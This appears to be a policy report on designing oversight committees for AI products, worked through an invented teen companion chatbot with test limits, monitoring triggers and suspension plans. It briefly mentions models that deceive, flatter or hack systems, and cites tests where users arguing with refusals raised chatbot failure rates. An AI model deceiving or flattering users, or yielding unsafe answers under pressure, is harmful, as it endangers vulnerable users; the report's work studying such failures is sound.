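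The accord mostly leaves out ethical questions. Its named risks are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. They don't include fairness, privacy or emotional dependence. An auditor could include some ethical testing under "alignment", for example by checking whether a model deceives or flatters people against its developer's wishes. This doesn't work when the developer wants the behaviour, as when a company designs a companion to be hard to leave. The accord also binds only its signatories, which don't include the small companies that make many companion apps and hiring tools.

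### Which stages each system covers

The FDA is the only one of these bodies that routinely makes an outside decision about a finished product before it goes on sale.

| System | Research | Development | Launch | Operation | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Exempt | Risk management and testing; official approval for planned trials on the public | Conformity assessment; rights assessment by some customers | Monitoring, incident reports, new assessment after a substantial modification | Usually the provider; authorities can step in later |
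| FDA, AI medical devices | Review board approval for trials on people | Tests to support the application | FDA authorisation for most devices above low risk | Reports of harm; updates within an approved plan, new application for other major changes | The FDA |
| US university review boards | Approval before a study on people | Only if the work is such a study | None | Follow-up of the study, not of any product | The board |
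| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review | Ethics statement before grant money | None | None | None | A faculty panel |
| White House accord | None | Internal monitoring during training | No approval needed | Monitoring, outside audit, reports to the board | The company |
| China's 2026 measures | Approval before covered work starts | Follow-up at least yearly | No separate approval | Unclear once the project ends | A company committee or service centre, with outside experts for listed projects |

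## How a review mechanism could be designed

No single body in those systems reviews a product at all four stages with the power to stop it. A company or a lawmaker could build a mechanism that does this from parts that mostly exist already. The companion chatbot for teenagers shows how the parts might fit together. The deadlines, limits and test results in this example are invented.

### Full review or a short form

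A committee that examines every product will have little time for the ones that matter most. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out a procedure for a company's own staff to audit an AI system during development. They say a company can apply it in full or in a lighter form, but do not specify which systems need the full version.

A company could decide which products need full review by asking four questions. Could the product seriously harm people who can't easily protect themselves, such as children or patients? Does it build a continuing relationship with its users? Does it affect anyone's access to work, money, housing or care? Can it act on the outside world before a person has checked what it is doing? One "yes" is enough to require full review. The companion gets at least two, while a tool that suggests titles for holiday photos gets none.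 The questions are about use because the same model could power both products.

For other products, the team fills out a short form describing whom the product might treat badly and how the team checked for this. A trained colleague from outside the team decides within two working days. If there is any doubt, the product goes to the full committee, as in China's simplified procedure.

Even products that look harmless need the short form. Raji and colleagues imagine a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The booth could exclude people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people, even though the worst outcome seems at first to be a disappointed customer. Their other imaginary case, a tool that screens for child abuse, plainly needs full review because a mistake could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

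Teams in a hurry will be tempted to answer "no" four times, so the committee should re-examine some short forms at random. If a company files 100 in a year and five of them should have gone to full review, checking 20 gives a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five.

### Evidence at each review point

Each review point should require only evidence that could change the decision. The company keeps this evidence in one file, an idea Raji and colleagues borrow from medical device makers' design history files. Someone who joins the committee two years later can then find out who approved the companion's memory feature and why.

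At the research stage there is no product to test, so the committee reads a plan. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who ran Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, report in *ESR* that early applicants named the risks of their projects and then argued that those risks were unlikely. The organisers changed the form so that applicants also had to explain what they would do about each risk.

One Stanford team wanted to build AI tutors. The panel worried that a system rewarded for long-term engagement would focus on the students who were easiest to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to test the system with diverse groups and to work with experts on educational equity. The companion's research plan has a similar problem, because it measures success in minutes of conversation. After the committee sends the plan back, the company drops that measure and agrees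 not to train the model on private conversations without permission.

During development, the company carries out a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering. The team lists the ways a design could fail, with the likelihood and severity of each, and tests the worst ones first. For the companion, these failures include missing a hint about suicide and discouraging a user from seeing friends. After reading the analysis, the committee rules out a romantic persona and requires engineers to build the memory so that the company can switch it off separately.

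For the launch, the committee needs a separate result for each kind of failure. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers aged 13 to 17, based on scenarios written by clinicians. An AI judge graded the replies on 22 criteria. When the researchers told the chatbots the user's age and instructed them to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the failure rate for indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A committee that saw only the overall figure might approve these instructions without knowing that they had not helped the users in most danger, those showing indirect signs of suicide risk.

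The committee should also ask for tests in which users argue with the chatbot's refusals. When the simulated teenagers did this, failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in chatbots without the extra instructions. Mock and colleagues tested models through their developers' programming interfaces, so the company can't assume that its finished companion would get the same results.

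Before testing begins, the committee decides that the companion may mishandle at most 5% of conversations in which a user hints at suicide. The companion mishandles 120 of 400 test conversations, or 30%, so the committee refuses the launch. The company adds a separate detector that interrupts the persona and offers a human counsellor. The companion then fails in 10 of 400 new conversations, or 2.5%, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 4.5%, which is below the limit. The committee accepts that rate for a small launch to older teenagers and records its reasons.

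| Stage | Evidence due | Decision on the companion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Purpose, data sources, likely harms and a response to each | Sent back, then approved | No reward for minutes of use; no private conversations without permission |
| Development | List of possible failures, prototype, early simulated conversations, trial with adults | Approved without a romantic persona | Memory that the company can switch off separately |
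| Launch | Result for each kind of failure against limits set beforehand; plans for complaints and suspension | Refused, then approved after a retest | Ages 16 and 17 only, 10,000 users for three months, memory off |
| Operation | Weekly sample of conversations, complaints, regular survey of users | Continue, restrict or suspend | Committee review every six months, and sooner after a trigger |

### Who decides, who pays and who can overrule

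A committee inside the company is the cheapest option and the best informed. Its members can inspect training data and unfinished versions, which outside auditors often can't. However, Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share the interests of the organisation they audit. Managers can also disband the committee whenever they like.

An outside board is harder for a company to ignore than an internal one. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) explains that a company can agree by contract to follow an outside board's decisions, although breaking the contract would at worst lead to contractual liability. But outsiders take longer to learn how the company works, and they cost more. Axon, which makes police equipment, paid each member of its ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting. For eleven members attending two meetings a year, that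 comes to $165,000 before travel. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, had a yearly budget of $20 million.

A public regulator could bind every competitor, and no company could dismiss it. But it would need scarce specialists, and in the United States a company might face many regulators with different rules. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills and warns that the resulting patchwork could complicate compliance without protecting children. A single national regulator would avoid that problem but would give one office great influence over what chatbots may say.

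For the companion, the best compromise seems to be an outside committee shared by several small companies, with a regulator entitled to inspect its records. The companies would split the cost of specialists, and the committee could afford to lose a client. A large developer could have its own staff review research and development, and an outside body review launch and operation.

The companion's committee has seven members. The company supplies an engineer and a privacy lawyer. The outsiders are a psychologist who treats adolescents, a parent, a nineteen-year-old who used such products at school, a specialist in research ethics and an AI tester. For reviews of studies on people, *Human participants in AI research* (2023) recommends a similar mix of scientists, community representatives and people who know research ethics.

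The parent and the psychologist will probably notice different things. In *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), parents and psychology experts judged real conversations between young people and AI companions. Parents often saw a risk as soon as emotional dependence or self-harm came up, whereas experts considered how often it came up and for how long. Both approaches are useful, because a single mention of self-harm can be an emergency, while dependence is hard to judge from one affectionate message.

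Disputes over appointments can end a committee before it starts work. In 2019, Google closed an outside advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members. Schuett and colleagues therefore favour having a special group choose the first members, who then choose their successors. They also say nobody should be able to remove members because of their decisions.

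Payment is harder to get right. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that auditors may go easy on a company that chooses and pays them, even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. They discuss payment through insurers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy, but recommend none of these because there is little evidence on how well they work. In an arrangement similar to Meta's, the companion's maker and the other clients pay into a trust three years in advance, which protects the committee until the money comes up for renewal. In other industries, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to the auditor's independence. The shared committee would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to keep each below 15%.

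Product managers can't overrule the committee, which would otherwise be as weak as many of the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed. The company's board of directors can overrule a refusal, but only if it publishes its reasons and votes by a majority at least as large as the committee's. Schuett and colleagues suggest this majority rule, and note that the law may limit how much power a company can hand over. An override weakens the review, since directors who own shares may want the launch, but the public will at least know who took responsibility for the launch.

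### Changes that reopen a decision

An approval should lapse when the facts behind it change. Brundage and colleagues propose that every certification list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and become invalid when one of them changes materially. They would review slow-changing factors, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year, and events, such as releases and incidents, as they happen. Automated monitoring would track the fastest changes.

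There is no agreement yet on which changes are material. California's Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment after a "substantial modification", and Brinsa (2026), in *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*, suggests that a memory upgrade or an adjustment that makes a chatbot warmer might count. The companion's committee avoids some of this uncertainty by listing changes that always reopen the decision: a new underlying model, memory, voice, a new persona, younger users, a price that depends on affection, or a change in what engineers reward the model for.

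For smaller changes, such as rewording the companion's instructions, the company repeats the launch tests. If every result stays within its limit, the update can go out the same day. The company must compare each version with both the previous one and the one the committee approved. Otherwise, ten updates that each raise the failure rate by only 0.3 percentage points would take it from 2.5% to 5.5%, past the limit.

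The company also needs its model supplier to promise notice of changes to the model, because an update could suddenly alter the companion's behavior even if the company itself changed nothing.

### A monitoring rule

New evidence can also reopen a decision, but the company will find that evidence easier to explain away if nobody has set a trigger for review beforehand. In this invented rule, a serious failure is a conversation in which the companion mishandles a sign that the user is in danger. The committee assumes that 80 in every 10,000 conversations contain such a sign. It expects 2 serious failures per 10,000 conversations at the 2.5% failure rate from the launch test, and would expect about 42 at the 52% rate that Mock and colleagues found for indirect signs of suicide risk.

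Each week the company samples 10,000 conversations at random, and the committee investigates if the checkers find 6 or more serious failures. If failures occur independently, their number $X$ roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. With an average of $\lambda$ failures per sample, the chance of an alarm is

$$P(X\ge 6)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{5}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}.$$

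If the true rate has not changed, $\lambda=2$ and the weekly chance of a false alarm is about 1.7%, or one every 60 weeks on average. If the rate triples, $\lambda=6$ and one week's sample raises the alarm about 55% of the time. The chance that four weekly samples all miss the change is $0.446^4\approx0.04$, so the rule detects it within four weeks about 96% of the time.

A lower trigger catches the change sooner but causes more false alarms:

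| Failures that trigger an investigation | False alarms per year | Chance of catching a tripled rate in one week | Chance within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 7.4 | 85% | over 99% |
| 5 or more | 2.7 | 71% | 99% |
| 6 or more | 0.9 | 55% | 96% |
| 7 or more | 0.2 | 39% | 86% |

Whether the extra false alarms are worth it depends on the size of the product. Once the companion has 100,000 conversations a day, a tripled rate means 40 additional serious failures daily. A trigger of 6 takes 1.8 weeks on average to raise the alarm, which allows about 500 additional failures. A trigger of 4 takes 1.2 weeks and allows about 330, but the company has to investigate six or seven more false alarms a year. If three people spend two days on each, that is about 40 person-days.

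Forty days is a small burden when a failure can leave a teenager in danger without help. But staff who repeatedly investigate false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously. The company could use both triggers. At 4 failures, one specialist would read the conversations the same day, and at 6, the committee would investigate.

The rule has weaknesses that no choice of trigger removes. It would detect a doubled rate in only about a fifth of weeks. It also depends on how many serious failures the checkers find. Reading 10,000 conversations at a minute each would take about 167 hours a week, so software would have to screen them first. If the screening caught half of the serious failures, a tripled rate would trigger the alarm in only 8% of weeks. The company can measure the share caught by slipping known failures into the sample. It should also sample at most one conversation per user, because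 one user's long crisis could otherwise produce several failures, and the rule assumes that failures are independent.

Dependence needs a separate check. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of research on young people and AI, describes teenagers who tried and failed to stop using companions, lost sleep and missed schoolwork. The company asks a random group of users about these problems every three months. A death or serious injury linked to the companion goes to the committee at once, regardless of the weekly count.

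### Complaints, publication and suspension

Users can complain through a button in the chat, and parents, teachers and classmates through a public page. Someone outside the product team replies within a day if anybody may be in danger, and otherwise within two weeks. The company shouldn't automatically tell parents about a teenager's complaint, unless someone's safety requires it. Mock and colleagues cite research showing that adolescents often fear a health provider they confide in will tell their parents, and the same fear could keep teenagers from using the button.

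The committee reads a random sample of complaints each month as well as the ones the company selects. A low number of complaints doesn't show that users are safe, because a teenager who depends on an AI companion may not want to report it.

Employees also need a way to raise concerns. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could serve as a contact for whistleblowers if employees trust it and at least one member knows how to protect them.

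People should also be able to challenge the committee. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a chance to correct factual errors, and to have their objections and the auditor's answers recorded. The companion's maker gets ten working days to correct such errors. Its appeal goes to three outside reviewers, rather than back to the same body, as happens in China. Parents and users can appeal against an approval if they bring new evidence.

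The committee publishes each decision with its reasons, the vote, the limits and the test results. It also reports yearly how many applications it refused or changed and how often directors overruled it. It keeps users' conversations and the exact test scripts private. Developers could train models on published scripts, and some scripts would be dangerous to publish even if they didn't. Mock and colleagues withheld their full scenarios because some contained requests for suicide methods or disclosures of abuse.

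California offers two models for publication. The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires companies to report yearly to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, and the office will post data from the reports online. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that the reports include the number of crisis referrals but no personal information about users. That number is hard to interpret alone, because it rises both when more users are in crisis and when the chatbot gets better at detecting them. According to the California Legislature's analysis, an earlier version of Adam's Law would have kept child safety audits confidential but let prosecutors and qualified researchers see them. The committee could share its full file with the same groups.

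If something goes badly wrong, people could die before the committee meets. The company's safety lead can therefore switch off a feature or restore an earlier version immediately, without asking the product manager. The committee's chair can suspend the whole product for seven days. The full committee must meet within that time, and the directors can't lift the suspension until it has met.

Suspending a companion chatbot can hurt the users it is meant to protect. Namvarpour and colleagues, who found that users can grieve over a chatbot, argue that companions need to support "healthy disengagement". *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* adds that restricting access may not solve the loneliness or low mood behind heavy use. Under the suspension plan, the company therefore keeps a plain version running to explain what has happened and connect users with human help. The company rehearses the plan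 before launch so that it can find any faults in the off switch before a crisis.

### Delay, paperwork and independence

The design reduces delay by sending most products to the short form and letting minor updates proceed based on test results. Full reviews have a deadline of 20 working days. If the committee meets its deadlines, the three approvals before launch could delay the companion by up to 60 working days, plus any time for resubmission, though the team can often continue with other parts of the product. If the committee misses a deadline, the work under review still cannot proceed, because automatic approval would reward a company for overwhelming its reviewers.

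A careful company is still at a disadvantage if a rival skips review and launches three months earlier. Only a rule that binds both can remove that disadvantage, but small companies may find such a rule expensive. The California State Assembly's analysis of another companion chatbot bill quotes the American Innovators Network, which said the bill imposed disproportionate costs on start-ups, and the Children's Advocacy Institute, which said it didn't protect children enough. A shared committee lowers the cost for start-ups but doesn't remove it.

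To limit paperwork, the company keeps one file and drops any document that hasn't influenced a decision in two years. Raji and colleagues advise against yes-or-no checklists and suggest asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk. A team can write a good description of a badly run test, so each year the committee picks a few results and has an outside tester repeat the tests on the product that customers use.

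Outside members, advance payment and published overrides make the committee more independent, but it still gets most of its information from the company. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. The committee could similarly treat missing evidence as a failed test, but this works only if its members know what to ask for. Experts are also scarce, and many of those who understand AI companies have worked for one or own shares in one. The committee can require them to disclose such ties and bar them from leading a review, but excluding them all might leave too few people to do the work.

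### Which parts organisations have tried

Several parts of the design have been used before. *Human participants in AI research* reports that Microsoft Research has had an ethics review programme since 2013 and Google DeepMind a review committee since 2019. DeepMind's committee played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Stanford's panel has shown that review can be tied to research funding and can vary with the size of a project. It asked all six large projects for a further response but let most small ones through. Medical device makers have long kept design history files, and factories have used control charts, which work much like the monitoring rule, since the 1920s.

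The evidence on outside boards is less encouraging. When Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2023, Meta's Oversight Board was the only AI ethics board whose decisions bound a company, and it ruled on posts, not product launches. Axon's board could only advise, so it had no power to stop the company's 2022 plan for drones with tasers in schools. Axon announced the plan without consulting the board first, and nine of the eleven members resigned, which drew attention to the plan.

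Raji and colleagues illustrated their audit with imaginary clients, so their paper doesn't show how well the audit works in a real company facing deadlines. Approvals that expire automatically exist in some form in information security and aviation, where products change less often than a chatbot does. Nobody appears to have combined all these parts for an AI companion, or measured whether the combination prevents harm.

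A shared committee could start to compare full review with the short form by assigning borderline products to one or the other at random, then comparing delays, complaints and serious failures a year later. It couldn't justify giving an AI companion for teenagers the short form for the sake of an experiment. For products like this, researchers would have to compare companies that adopt review at different times, using the same weekly sample before and after each company adopts it.
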